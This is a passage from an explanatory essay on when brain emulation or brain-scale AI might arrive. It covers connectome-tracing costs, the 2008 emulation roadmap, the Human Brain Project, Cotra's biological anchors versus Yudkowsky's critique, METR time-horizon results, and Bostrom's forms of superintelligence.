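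The next step, scanning, destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. At a resolution of ten nanometres, the images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. Expansion microscopy, a newer alternative, uses a polymer that swells the tissue to up to twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can resolve the synapses. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes reveal very little about.

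Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and fix these mistakes. By Schons's figures, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has scanned in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers have identified about 16,000 cells in it and fully checked 104.

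The usual measure of progress in tracing is the cost per neuron. It fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals, halving roughly every five years. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require lowering the cost to one cent per neuron. Reaching that cost would take 13 more halvings, or about 70 years at the old pace.

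A connectome shows which cells connect but not how they behave. Electron-microscope images show little about a cell's receptors or its ion channels (the pores that let current through its membrane), which affect how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Modellers therefore adjust these properties until the model's activity matches recordings, preferably from the animal whose brain they later scanned. Such paired data are very rare. Even with them, different settings may fit the recordings equally well, so researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

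Nobody can record every neuron in a large brain, so modellers would have to predict how a cell behaves from its shape and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem. Unlike recording and tracing, it has no trend that forecasters could use to estimate a date.

Running the model is the step closest to completion. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 graphics chips, and a human brain about 20,000. The chips would spend most of their time moving data, not calculating. Under Carlsmith's central estimate of computation, by contrast, one H100 counts as one brain. If Schons's chips are roughly equivalent to H100s, Colossus 2, the largest data center, could run only about 75 simplified human brains, short of the 100-brain milestone.

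Finally, researchers test the model against a living animal. They check whether it predicts neural activity that they didn't use to build it, compare its movements in a simulated body with the animal's, and silence the same neurons in both to see whether the effects match. Standardised tests of activity prediction now exist, but there is no agreed standard for when a model counts as an emulation.

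### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They listed eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain, from whole mental functions (level 1) to quantum states (level 11), and estimated the computing power needed for most of them. They extended two hardware trends to estimate when $1 million would buy that much power. The price of a given computing speed was falling tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers.

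| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Single neurons, spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 | 2087 |
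| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Also the position of the complexes in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 | 2201 |

Most of the workshop's participants expected a model between levels 4 and 6 to be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. Their table supports this only if computing follows the supercomputer trend or someone spends far more than $1 million. With a budget of $1 billion, the level 5 dates become 2022 and 2049.

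The level 4 figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s seems to contain an arithmetic error. It is based on 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Correcting it would delay the level 4 dates by four to six years. Both figures are above Carlsmith's range, mainly because this kind of model updates every synapse at every time step.

Eighteen years later, the supercomputer trend looks too optimistic. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought less than a tenth of the published figure for level 4. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1 million will buy level 4 in about 2032 and level 5 in about 2054. A $1 billion project could afford level 5 in about 2037. Both $1 million dates fall between those in the table's two columns, so the roadmap has been reasonably accurate as a hardware forecast.

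But the years in the table refer only to hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. Zanichelli and colleagues now see the shortage of biological data as the more fundamental limit. Among hardware problems, they rank memory and the connections between chips ahead of processing speed.

### Markram's ten years and Eliasmith's fifty

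In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he promised to send a hologram to talk to the audience if it worked, according to Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises*.

Markram led Blue Brain, which was then modelling a column of cortex with about 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. Going from 10,000 neurons to the human brain's 86 billion takes 23 doublings, so to finish in ten years, the model would have had to double in size about every five months. No computing trend of the time was nearly that fast, and faster computers would not have supplied the missing measurements.

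The European Union nevertheless backed the idea in 2013 with the Human Brain Project, which was promised €1 billion. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Markram again said that a cell-by-cell simulation of the human brain would take a decade. In 2014 he and two colleagues cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left the project. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and signatures soon passed 800, according to another Scientific American article. The project's board replaced its three-person executive committee in February 2015, and Markram lost his leading position.

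The project ended in September 2023, after about 500 scientists had spent €607 million. They had produced:

- an atlas with detailed maps of about 200 brain regions
- EBRAINS, an online platform with data and simulation tools
- a map of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses
- personalised brain models for locating the source of epileptic seizures, in a trial with 356 patients

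The Human Brain Project had 3,137 publications, according to its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. But nobody had simulated a human brain, and the hippocampus map has only about 1/17,000 as many neurons as a whole brain. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Yves Frégnac, a member of the project. The missing €400 million probably made little difference to the original goal, because a human connectome would cost far more than that even today.

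Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models at the University of Waterloo in Canada, allowed much more time, predicting in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015) that convincing artificial minds would arrive within fifty years, or by about 2065. He assumed that the number of neurons a computer can simulate in real time would double every 18 months, or grow tenfold every five years. Models with tens of millions of neurons already existed, though not all of them ran in real time. Starting from ten million, that rate would reach the brain's 100 billion in twenty years, around 2035. He thought ordinary computers would eventually need too much power, so he expected artificial minds to run on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons.

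Eliasmith proposed designing a model of the brain rather than copying a particular one. His team designed the connections in its model, Spaun, so that it could recognise digits, count and draw with a simulated arm. This approach requires fewer measurements than copying a brain but more theory, and he thought the difficulty of integrating so many abilities was perhaps the most fragile part of his forecast.

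He also relied on getting better data about real brains. He thought that the Human Brain Project, which was European, and a similar American programme had enough money to ensure "a good measure of success". The Human Brain Project's record weakens that part of his argument, although it is too early to judge a forecast for the 2060s.

### Simulations as large as a brain

A simulation with as many neurons as a human brain has existed since 2005. The early runs in this table come from Sandberg and Bostrom, and the Fudan run from Schons.

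| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10¹⁵ | 50 days |
| IBM Blue Gene, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | 99 minutes |
| IBM Blue Gene, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 seconds |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | about 52 trillion | 2 minutes |

Izhikevich, whose simplified neuron model Carlsmith used, needed only 27 processors because he accepted a long run time. The 2006 run was slow for its size because it used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and divided each neuron into six parts. The K computer's network, usually described as 1% of a human brain, had 2% of a brain's neurons and about 1% of its synapses, if a brain has 10¹⁵ synapses.

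These runs can be roughly compared by multiplying the number of synapses by the simulation's speed relative to real time. The K computer could have handled about 4 billion synapses in real time, and the Fudan machine, 11 years later, about 430 billion, a hundred times more. Simulating a human brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in real time would require another 230- to 2,300-fold increase. At the same pace, that would take 13 to 19 years, putting the date between 2037 and 2043. The trend is not steady, though, because the 2007 Blue Gene run already managed 5 billion, more than the K computer.

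Even a simulation that runs in real time would not be a model of a brain if researchers had made up its connections. Izhikevich's computers could not store 10¹⁵ synapses, so his program regenerated each one from a formula each time it was needed. A network that works this way can't keep the changes that learning makes to its connections.

The Fudan team used 14,000 chips to simulate five minutes of activity. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan can indicate which regions are linked, but it is far too coarse to show which neurons in one region connect to which in another. The team also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain.

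The missing list of where the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses lead would fill 450 to 4,500 terabytes, since identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 36 bits. Recording the strength of each synapse would take more space. A computer can fill such a list with random entries in a realistic proportion, and the resulting network may show rhythms like those of a brain, but it will not contain anyone's memories or skills.

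Eliasmith reports that IBM simulated up to 500 billion neurons, almost six times as many as a person has, to test the design of a neuromorphic chip. The simulation was useful for engineering, but it was not a mind despite its size.

### Worms, flies, fish and mice in 2026

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that measured wiring makes a difference. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model based on the connectome of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, its activity matched recordings from real flies fairly well. The model also reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. However, most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and the model couldn't learn.

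In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, demonstrated a fly-brain model connected to a simulated body. The simulated fly walked, turned and groomed its antennae, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, but no rules for changing those synapses, so it can't form memories. Nexithon Technologies reports a "behavior accuracy" of 91%, which is hard to interpret because the field has no standard test. The model doesn't meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for an emulation, which include connections that change.

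The worm *C. elegans* is a harder case for optimists, because nobody has emulated it even though it has only 302 neurons and its connectome has been available for forty years. Models now reproduce some of its basic behaviour in a simulated body. Schons replies that the worm's neural activity is unusually hard to record. Its head can swing nearly twice its own diameter in a second, and even the best recordings of freely moving worms include less than a third of the neurons.

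That is a fair explanation, but it doesn't help the case for a human emulation. Computers of the 1980s could have run a model of 302 neurons, so the delay shows that a connectome and enough computing achieve little without data on activity. Those data will also be missing for most of a human brain.

Young zebrafish may offer the best test of whether researchers can work out a brain's activity from its wiring. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to complete the map of the brain's wiring in 2026. Existing fish models cover narrower functions, such as holding the eyes in position or swimming along with a moving scene.

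The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked the reconstruction of only a small fraction of the neurons. Schons puts the largest regional models at about 50,000 neurons, while the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, mentions one with 230,000. In late 2025, researchers from the institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They had to estimate most of the wiring because nobody has mapped all of it.

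Some projects to model the human brain don't use a connectome. Stanford University plans to train a model on brain recordings that scientists will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model might predict a brain's responses well enough to be useful in medicine, although The Transmitter reports doubts about whether it would be useful or feasible. It would be closer to the language model trained on a diary than to an emulation.

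### What AI-assisted tracing changes

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost and time needed to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough.

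The main reason is better tracing. PATHFINDER, a system from Google Research, uses a neural network trained on thousands of checked reconstructions to recognise the shapes of real neurons. It rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape, and Schons credits it with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold. At the historical pace, the total cost per neuron would have taken more than thirty years to fall by that much. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is working on the same problem by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart.

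PATHFINDER alone would not bring the price down to $100 million. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading costs by 80 leaves about $90–260 million, before the cost of imaging. Even if each mouse neuron takes half an hour to check instead of 40 hours, checking 70 million of them would take 35 million hours, or about 17,500 working years. Schons's low figure therefore depends on cheaper imaging with expansion microscopy and on nearly complete automation of proofreading. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems easier to defend.

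The American National Institutes of Health has a slower schedule. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

For a human brain, Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first and tens of billions for each later one. His dates for complete emulations are:

| Brain | Expected date | Cost | How far off he thinks he could be |
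|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | 2029–2034 | about $100 million | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

He calls these dates optimistic, and the mouse and human dates each depend on first succeeding with a smaller brain. With his margin of error, the human date could fall between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. The budget for the whole emulation also looks low, because the connectome alone would exceed it unless scanning becomes several times cheaper.

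The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". Its article reports on work that Schons led and one of the institute's researchers co-authored, so it is not independent confirmation. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of "before mid-century" is older and based mostly on computing trends, so its rough agreement with the new date is also weak evidence.

AI-assisted tracing makes a mouse connectome in the 2030s now seem plausible, whereas the Wellcome estimate made it look unaffordable. It changes the date of a human emulation much less, because it doesn't help record a living brain. AI might eventually learn to predict how neurons behave from their structure, but it would first need many paired recordings and scans, which only laboratory work can provide. Schons also doubts that faster software would speed up the whole process in proportion, since chemistry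 and physics limit how quickly tissue can be fixed, expanded and imaged.

If someone built a human emulation in the late 2040s, they could copy it without scanning another brain, so each copy would need only hardware. Schons's 20,000 chips cost about $520 million at 2025 prices for an H100. If memory and processing power both get cheaper at the rate price-performance is now improving, the same capacity will cost roughly $50,000 by the late 2040s. A hundred copies would then need about $5 million of chips, and a billion copies about $50 trillion, or half of current world output.

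## Whether brain-scale hardware produces human-level ability

Machine learning has advanced much further than brain emulation, and it doesn't require a map of the brain. A developer starts with an artificial neural network whose connections have random strengths. A training program then adjusts those strengths, called parameters, until the network does its task well.

Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program uses a procedure called gradient descent. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the program strengthens whatever led to successful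 answers.

The resulting systems can translate, write software and discuss law, although nobody programmed rules for these tasks. Their units resemble neurons only loosely, and none of their connections are copied from a brain. A forecast based on machine learning therefore doesn't need connectomes or brain recordings, but it has to include the cost of training.

### Running a model and training it

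A trained language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, because the program also has to work out how to adjust each parameter.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Suppose it produces ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read:

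**running: 2 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 10 = 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s**

**training: 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ operations**

A computer with about 1/300 of the speed in Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) could run the model comfortably, but would take about 2,850 years to train it. A computer with the full 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take ten years, and Colossus 2 at its peak speed would take three and a half minutes.

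Dividing the training figure by the running figure cancels out the number of parameters, so the ratio depends on how much text the model learns from and how fast it later produces text. Neither depends on the speed of a brain, so a forecaster who knows when hardware will match that speed still knows very little about when anyone can afford to train a capable system.

The gap also benefits the developer after training. A computer that trained GPT-3 in 90 days could then run more than 11,000 copies of it at once, if processing speed were the only limit.

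### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to improve on the older forecasts by estimating when a project could afford to train advanced AI, instead of when hardware could run it. Her target was transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called the starting points for her estimates "biological anchors" because they came from brains and evolution.

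Cotra allowed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running the trained network, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate. A network of that size might have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She extrapolated from smaller networks to estimate that it would need roughly 10¹³ training examples.

She also needed to know how long the network would have to work on an example before the training program could tell whether it had done well. A second of human-speed work may be enough for predicting a word, while running a company might take a year. The total is then:

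**training compute = FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples**

Cotra considered a range of lengths, because nobody knew which one transformative AI would require. She also included two quite different estimates, but gave them little weight. One was the computation a single brain performs while a person grows up. The other was the computation all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, in case researchers had to repeat evolution's search.

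| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Time on Colossus 2 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| One brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years | 10²⁴ | 11 minutes |
| 10¹³ examples of one second | 10²⁹ | 2 years |
| 10¹³ examples of one hour | 3.6 × 10³² | 7,600 years |
| 10¹³ examples of one year | 3 × 10³⁶ | 67 million years |
| All of evolution | about 10⁴¹ | 2 trillion years |

Cotra then estimated how quickly these requirements would become affordable as chips got cheaper, budgets grew, and better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given result. She assumed that better algorithms would halve this computation every two to three years.

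Suppose a project can use 10²⁸ operations at the end of 2026, which is what Colossus 2 could do in eleven weeks at peak speed. Training on one-hour examples needs 36,000 times more, or 15.1 doublings. If algorithms improve twofold every 2.5 years, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years and budgets double every two years, the project gains about 1.5 doublings a year from the three together and reaches the required amount in early 2037.

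For each year, Cotra estimated the probability that a project could afford each kind of training. She then averaged these probabilities, giving more weight to the kinds of training she found more plausible. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 she moved her median from 2052 to about 2040, partly because training on short examples looked more promising than before.

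The model gives the probability that a project could afford the computing, which is slightly different from the probability that someone builds the AI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, quotes Cotra's warnings about this in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for years as early as 2025, when a lack of data or testing could hold up a project that had enough chips, and too low for years as late as 2075, because people would probably have found a different method by then.

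### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI since the 1990s, attacked the whole approach in 2021, in a long imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of only the first, and almost no idea how much computing each level of knowledge requires, so they can't tell when the hardware will be enough.

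Yudkowsky also thinks that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He argues by analogy that nobody would predict human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses, and he sees no better reason to expect it when a computer matches the brain's operations per second.

The comparison works well against the view that matching the brain's speed is enough for human-level ability. It works less well against the weaker claim that a computer far slower than a brain probably can't do what a brain does. Yudkowsky would not fully accept even the weaker claim, since he thinks a good enough designer could build a mind that needs much less computing than a brain.

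Yudkowsky's second complaint is that such forecasts keep failing. He reads Moravec's 1988 book as predicting human-level AI for around 2010. In 1999, as a teenager, he himself gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity. He also cites Charles Platt's half-joking law that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's median was close to that, at 32 years away when she published it.

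Yudkowsky's history of machine learning is more persuasive than the joke. When Moravec wrote his book, people programmed a chess computer and then ran it, and networks more than a few layers deep learned badly. Even in 2007, the winning entry in a contest to predict how Netflix customers would rate films averaged 107 models, because nobody knew how to get similar gains by giving one model more computing power. Moravec could not have included the cost of an enormous training run in his forecast, because nobody yet had reason to think such a run would be useful.

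The same history counts against assuming that better algorithms reduce the computing required at a steady rate. Yudkowsky points out that if they halve it every two to three years, a team limited to the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of a decade later. That seems very unlikely, because the team would have lacked ideas that more chips could not supply.

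In about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why computing should keep improving at the same pace for decades after machines had matched people, given that such machines could do research thousands of times faster. Kurzweil answered that their research would keep the trend going. If Yudkowsky is right, machines as capable as people would change the growth rate, and a forecaster could not use one doubling time to project the billion-brain date from the first milestone.

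### Replies to the objection

Karnofsky replies that Yudkowsky misread what the estimates are for. He had already argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra's method gives rough limits. If a project can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force in some year, someone will probably have built transformative AI by then, using that method or a cheaper one. A new method would make the date earlier without making the limit wrong.

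This reply holds only if brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky doubted it would. He mostly expected a network with GPT-3's design, scaled to brain size and trained with 2021 methods, to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a close variant of that design would probably succeed, given decades to improve it.

There is also some tension in Yudkowsky's position. He says that the brain estimates are irrelevant but also that they are too high, and an estimate that is reliably too high is useful as an upper limit. He has an imaginary Open Philanthropy raise this point and concedes that "there's some justice to that". He then separates the two claims, saying that the method reveals very little and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

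Hardware may also roughly limit how early human-level AI could arrive. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that human-level AI was unlikely when the best supercomputers did 10⁷ operations per second, and that it would be surprising not to have it once they did 10¹⁹. Yudkowsky answers that such a wide range could easily be right by accident. His objection is reasonable, because computing speed would take 60 years to grow that much if it doubled every 18 months.

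Karnofsky thinks Moravec did impressively well for someone predicting an unknown technology decades ahead. Karnofsky's argument was partly circular in 2021, because he was comparing Moravec's dates with his own expectation of transformative AI around 2060. But learning systems with wide abilities soon arrived, and the timing looks good for the early forecasts. Moravec had expected cheap computers to match the brain in the 2020s, and GPT-3's training in 2020 took about a third of the operations a brain performs in 30 years, on Carlsmith's central estimate.

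That match is less impressive than it looks. Carlsmith's range for the brain puts 30 years of thinking between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations, so models trained with very different amounts of computing could all count as matching it. GPT-3 also learned from text written by millions of people, and no brain estimate includes the work of writing it. Without the internet, the same chips might have produced a much less capable system in 2020. Moravec's date has held up better than his explanation of how machines would acquire their abilities.

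### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a system should succeed half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure after timing experts on a mix of existing and new tasks.

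The best systems had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, and they estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

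Cotra, who now works at METR, has found this pace hard to predict. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards had a horizon of about 12 hours, so she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The November figure is nevertheless close to her January forecast, although METR had since added harder tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

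The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

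AI agents have done less well on ordinary research work than on METR's checkable tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI says that people are still central to developing AI.

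METR found a similar weakness when it tested judgement. Its staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this pattern. During training, a program can check proofs or run code millions of times, but it can't easily check whether a new line of research is worth pursuing. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

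### How the forecasts compare with the evidence

The results of 2026 count against some of what both sides expected. Networks trained by gradient descent have gone far beyond the level at which Yudkowsky thought they would probably stall. He could fairly answer that he was talking about GPT-3's design and the methods of 2021, and that developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. But developers did not need a completely new approach to get this far.

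Cotra's figures for the computing required now look high, at least for the abilities that AI has already shown. Colossus 2, the largest data center in the world, could perform only about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days at peak speed. So developers probably trained the models that METR tested with less than a seventh of the computing that Cotra's method gives for one-second examples, and a tiny fraction of what it gives for one-hour examples. Yet these models can complete some tasks that take people more than a day.

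Her defenders can reply that she was estimating the cost of transformative AI, and economic growth has not yet changed as it did in the Industrial Revolution. They can also say that an upper limit is supposed to be too high. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the method much less useful for choosing a date, because knowing only that AI would probably arrive before 2052 would not have prepared a forecaster for 2026.

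Yudkowsky's central point has held up better than his prediction. Developers made their fastest progress where a computer could check the answers, and nobody could have learned that from an estimate of the brain's computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' finding on prices also suggests knowledge has advanced faster than Cotra assumed. The price of a given test score fell by a factor of three to seven a year for reasons other than cheaper chips, whereas she expected algorithms to halve the cost of training in two to three years. The comparison is rough, because their figure covers the price of using a model and includes the effects of competition.

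There is also now some evidence on the question Yudkowsky put to Kurzweil. Newsroom America mentions an earlier, heavily redacted METR study that suggests AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This speed-up is in software, and chip factories may not get faster at the same rate, but it still makes a constant growth rate until 2050 harder to defend.

The hardware forecasters were right in an important way, because systems with wide abilities appeared within a few years of training runs reaching brain-like amounts of computing. But a computer with the speed of one brain was not enough. Someone who took Moravec seriously in 1998 would have been better prepared for the 2020s than someone who ignored him. Still, this record is weak support for the next step, from one brain to a billion, because it is a single example.

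### Why ability cannot be counted in brains

These results can't be converted into brain-equivalents that rate a system as worth 100 people or a billion, because the abilities of AI systems are far too uneven for a single scale. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these systems "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

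If a system does one job a thousand times as well as a person and can't do another at all, the ordinary average of its scores is 500 times the human level, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is zero. Neither average is the correct one, and the result can also depend on which jobs the tester includes and how much weight each gets.

Time horizons look like a way around this, because they measure every task in hours of human work. But the answer depends heavily on the tasks and the success rate the tester chooses:

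| What the system does | Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks with checkable answers, best public models | 50% | up to 27 hours |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | 46% | 2–4 hours |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | 80% | about 12 minutes |
| Questions answered without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 | 50% | about 3 minutes |

The 12 minutes comes from figures in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best systems should manage 26.7-hour tasks at 80% reliability, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. The gap is 33-fold when he compares the same models. Some of the gap may arise because researchers sometimes give their agents vague or impossible tasks, and because the 26.7 hours is Naam's own reconstruction, not a METR measurement. But even a much smaller gap would be a serious problem for converting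 benchmark results into numbers of workers.

The last row comes from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. On that measure the horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, far more slowly than METR's. A forecaster could therefore find exponential growth in both sets of results but get very different dates from them.

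Task length in hours is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For an AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

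Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has a consistent unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but one more point on a test doesn't always mean the same improvement in ability. Test scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not that it is twice as good, let alone a billion times as good.

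A data center's owner can count how many copies of a model it runs, but every copy has the same weaknesses. If one copy can't design a useful test for AI systems, a million copies might produce a good one among many bad ones. Someone would still have to recognise it, and that takes the kind of judgement the models lack.

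## Combining many brain-equivalents into one system

Suppose later models lose these weaknesses, and each copy can do any work a person could do at a computer. A data center with the capacity of a billion brains might then run a billion copies at human speed, fewer copies much faster, or one network a billion times larger. A forecast in brain-equivalents gives the same date for all three, although they would be very different systems.

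Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a name for each. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the book, explains them roughly as follows:

- Collective superintelligence: many smaller minds working together. It does best on jobs that divide into parts, and it improves when someone adds minds or organises them better.
- Speed superintelligence: a mind that does what a person can do, only faster.
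- Quality superintelligence: a mind that can do intellectual work people can't do in practice.

Bostrom seems to have changed his mind about collective superintelligence. In 1998 he excluded companies and science from his definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects: "you can't have a real-time conversation with 'the scientific community'". In his 2014 book, a large and very well coordinated organisation qualifies if it can solve problems in enough fields. So whether a billion copies in one data center count as one system depends partly on the definition.

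### One faster mind or one larger mind

Speed is the most useful form of extra capacity. The reading-group guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one.

But adding chips doesn't make any single chip faster, so it speeds up a mind only while there is still work to split among them. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a rough illustration of what physics allows, not a prediction. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second at most. Even if imitating one spike took 1,000 transistor steps in a row, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. On that figure, a machine with the capacity of a billion brains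 could run 100,000 minds at 10,000 times human speed, but not one mind at a billion times human speed.

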